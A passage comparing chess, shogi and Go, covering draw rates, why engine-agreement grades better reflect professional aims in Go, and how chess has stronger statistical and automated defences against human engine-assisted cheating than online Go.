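Another difference is that draws are common in chess but rare in shogi and Go. Yamamura and Hayashi cite a draw rate of 53.4 per cent for chess between 1970 and 2017, against 0.7 per cent in professional shogi. A chess player who follows the engine perfectly may only draw, which is a reason to deviate from its best line. A Go player who reaches an even position can still win by half a point, and so has less reason to play an inferior move just to keep a chance of winning. Engine grades should therefore be a better measure of what professionals are trying to do in Go than in chess.

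Chess also has more developed defences against cheating than Go. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, describes in *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026) his work on statistical methods for judging accusations, and the big chess sites automatically check for engine use. Online chess has therefore grown with some protection for honest players, while many online Go games still depend on trust.
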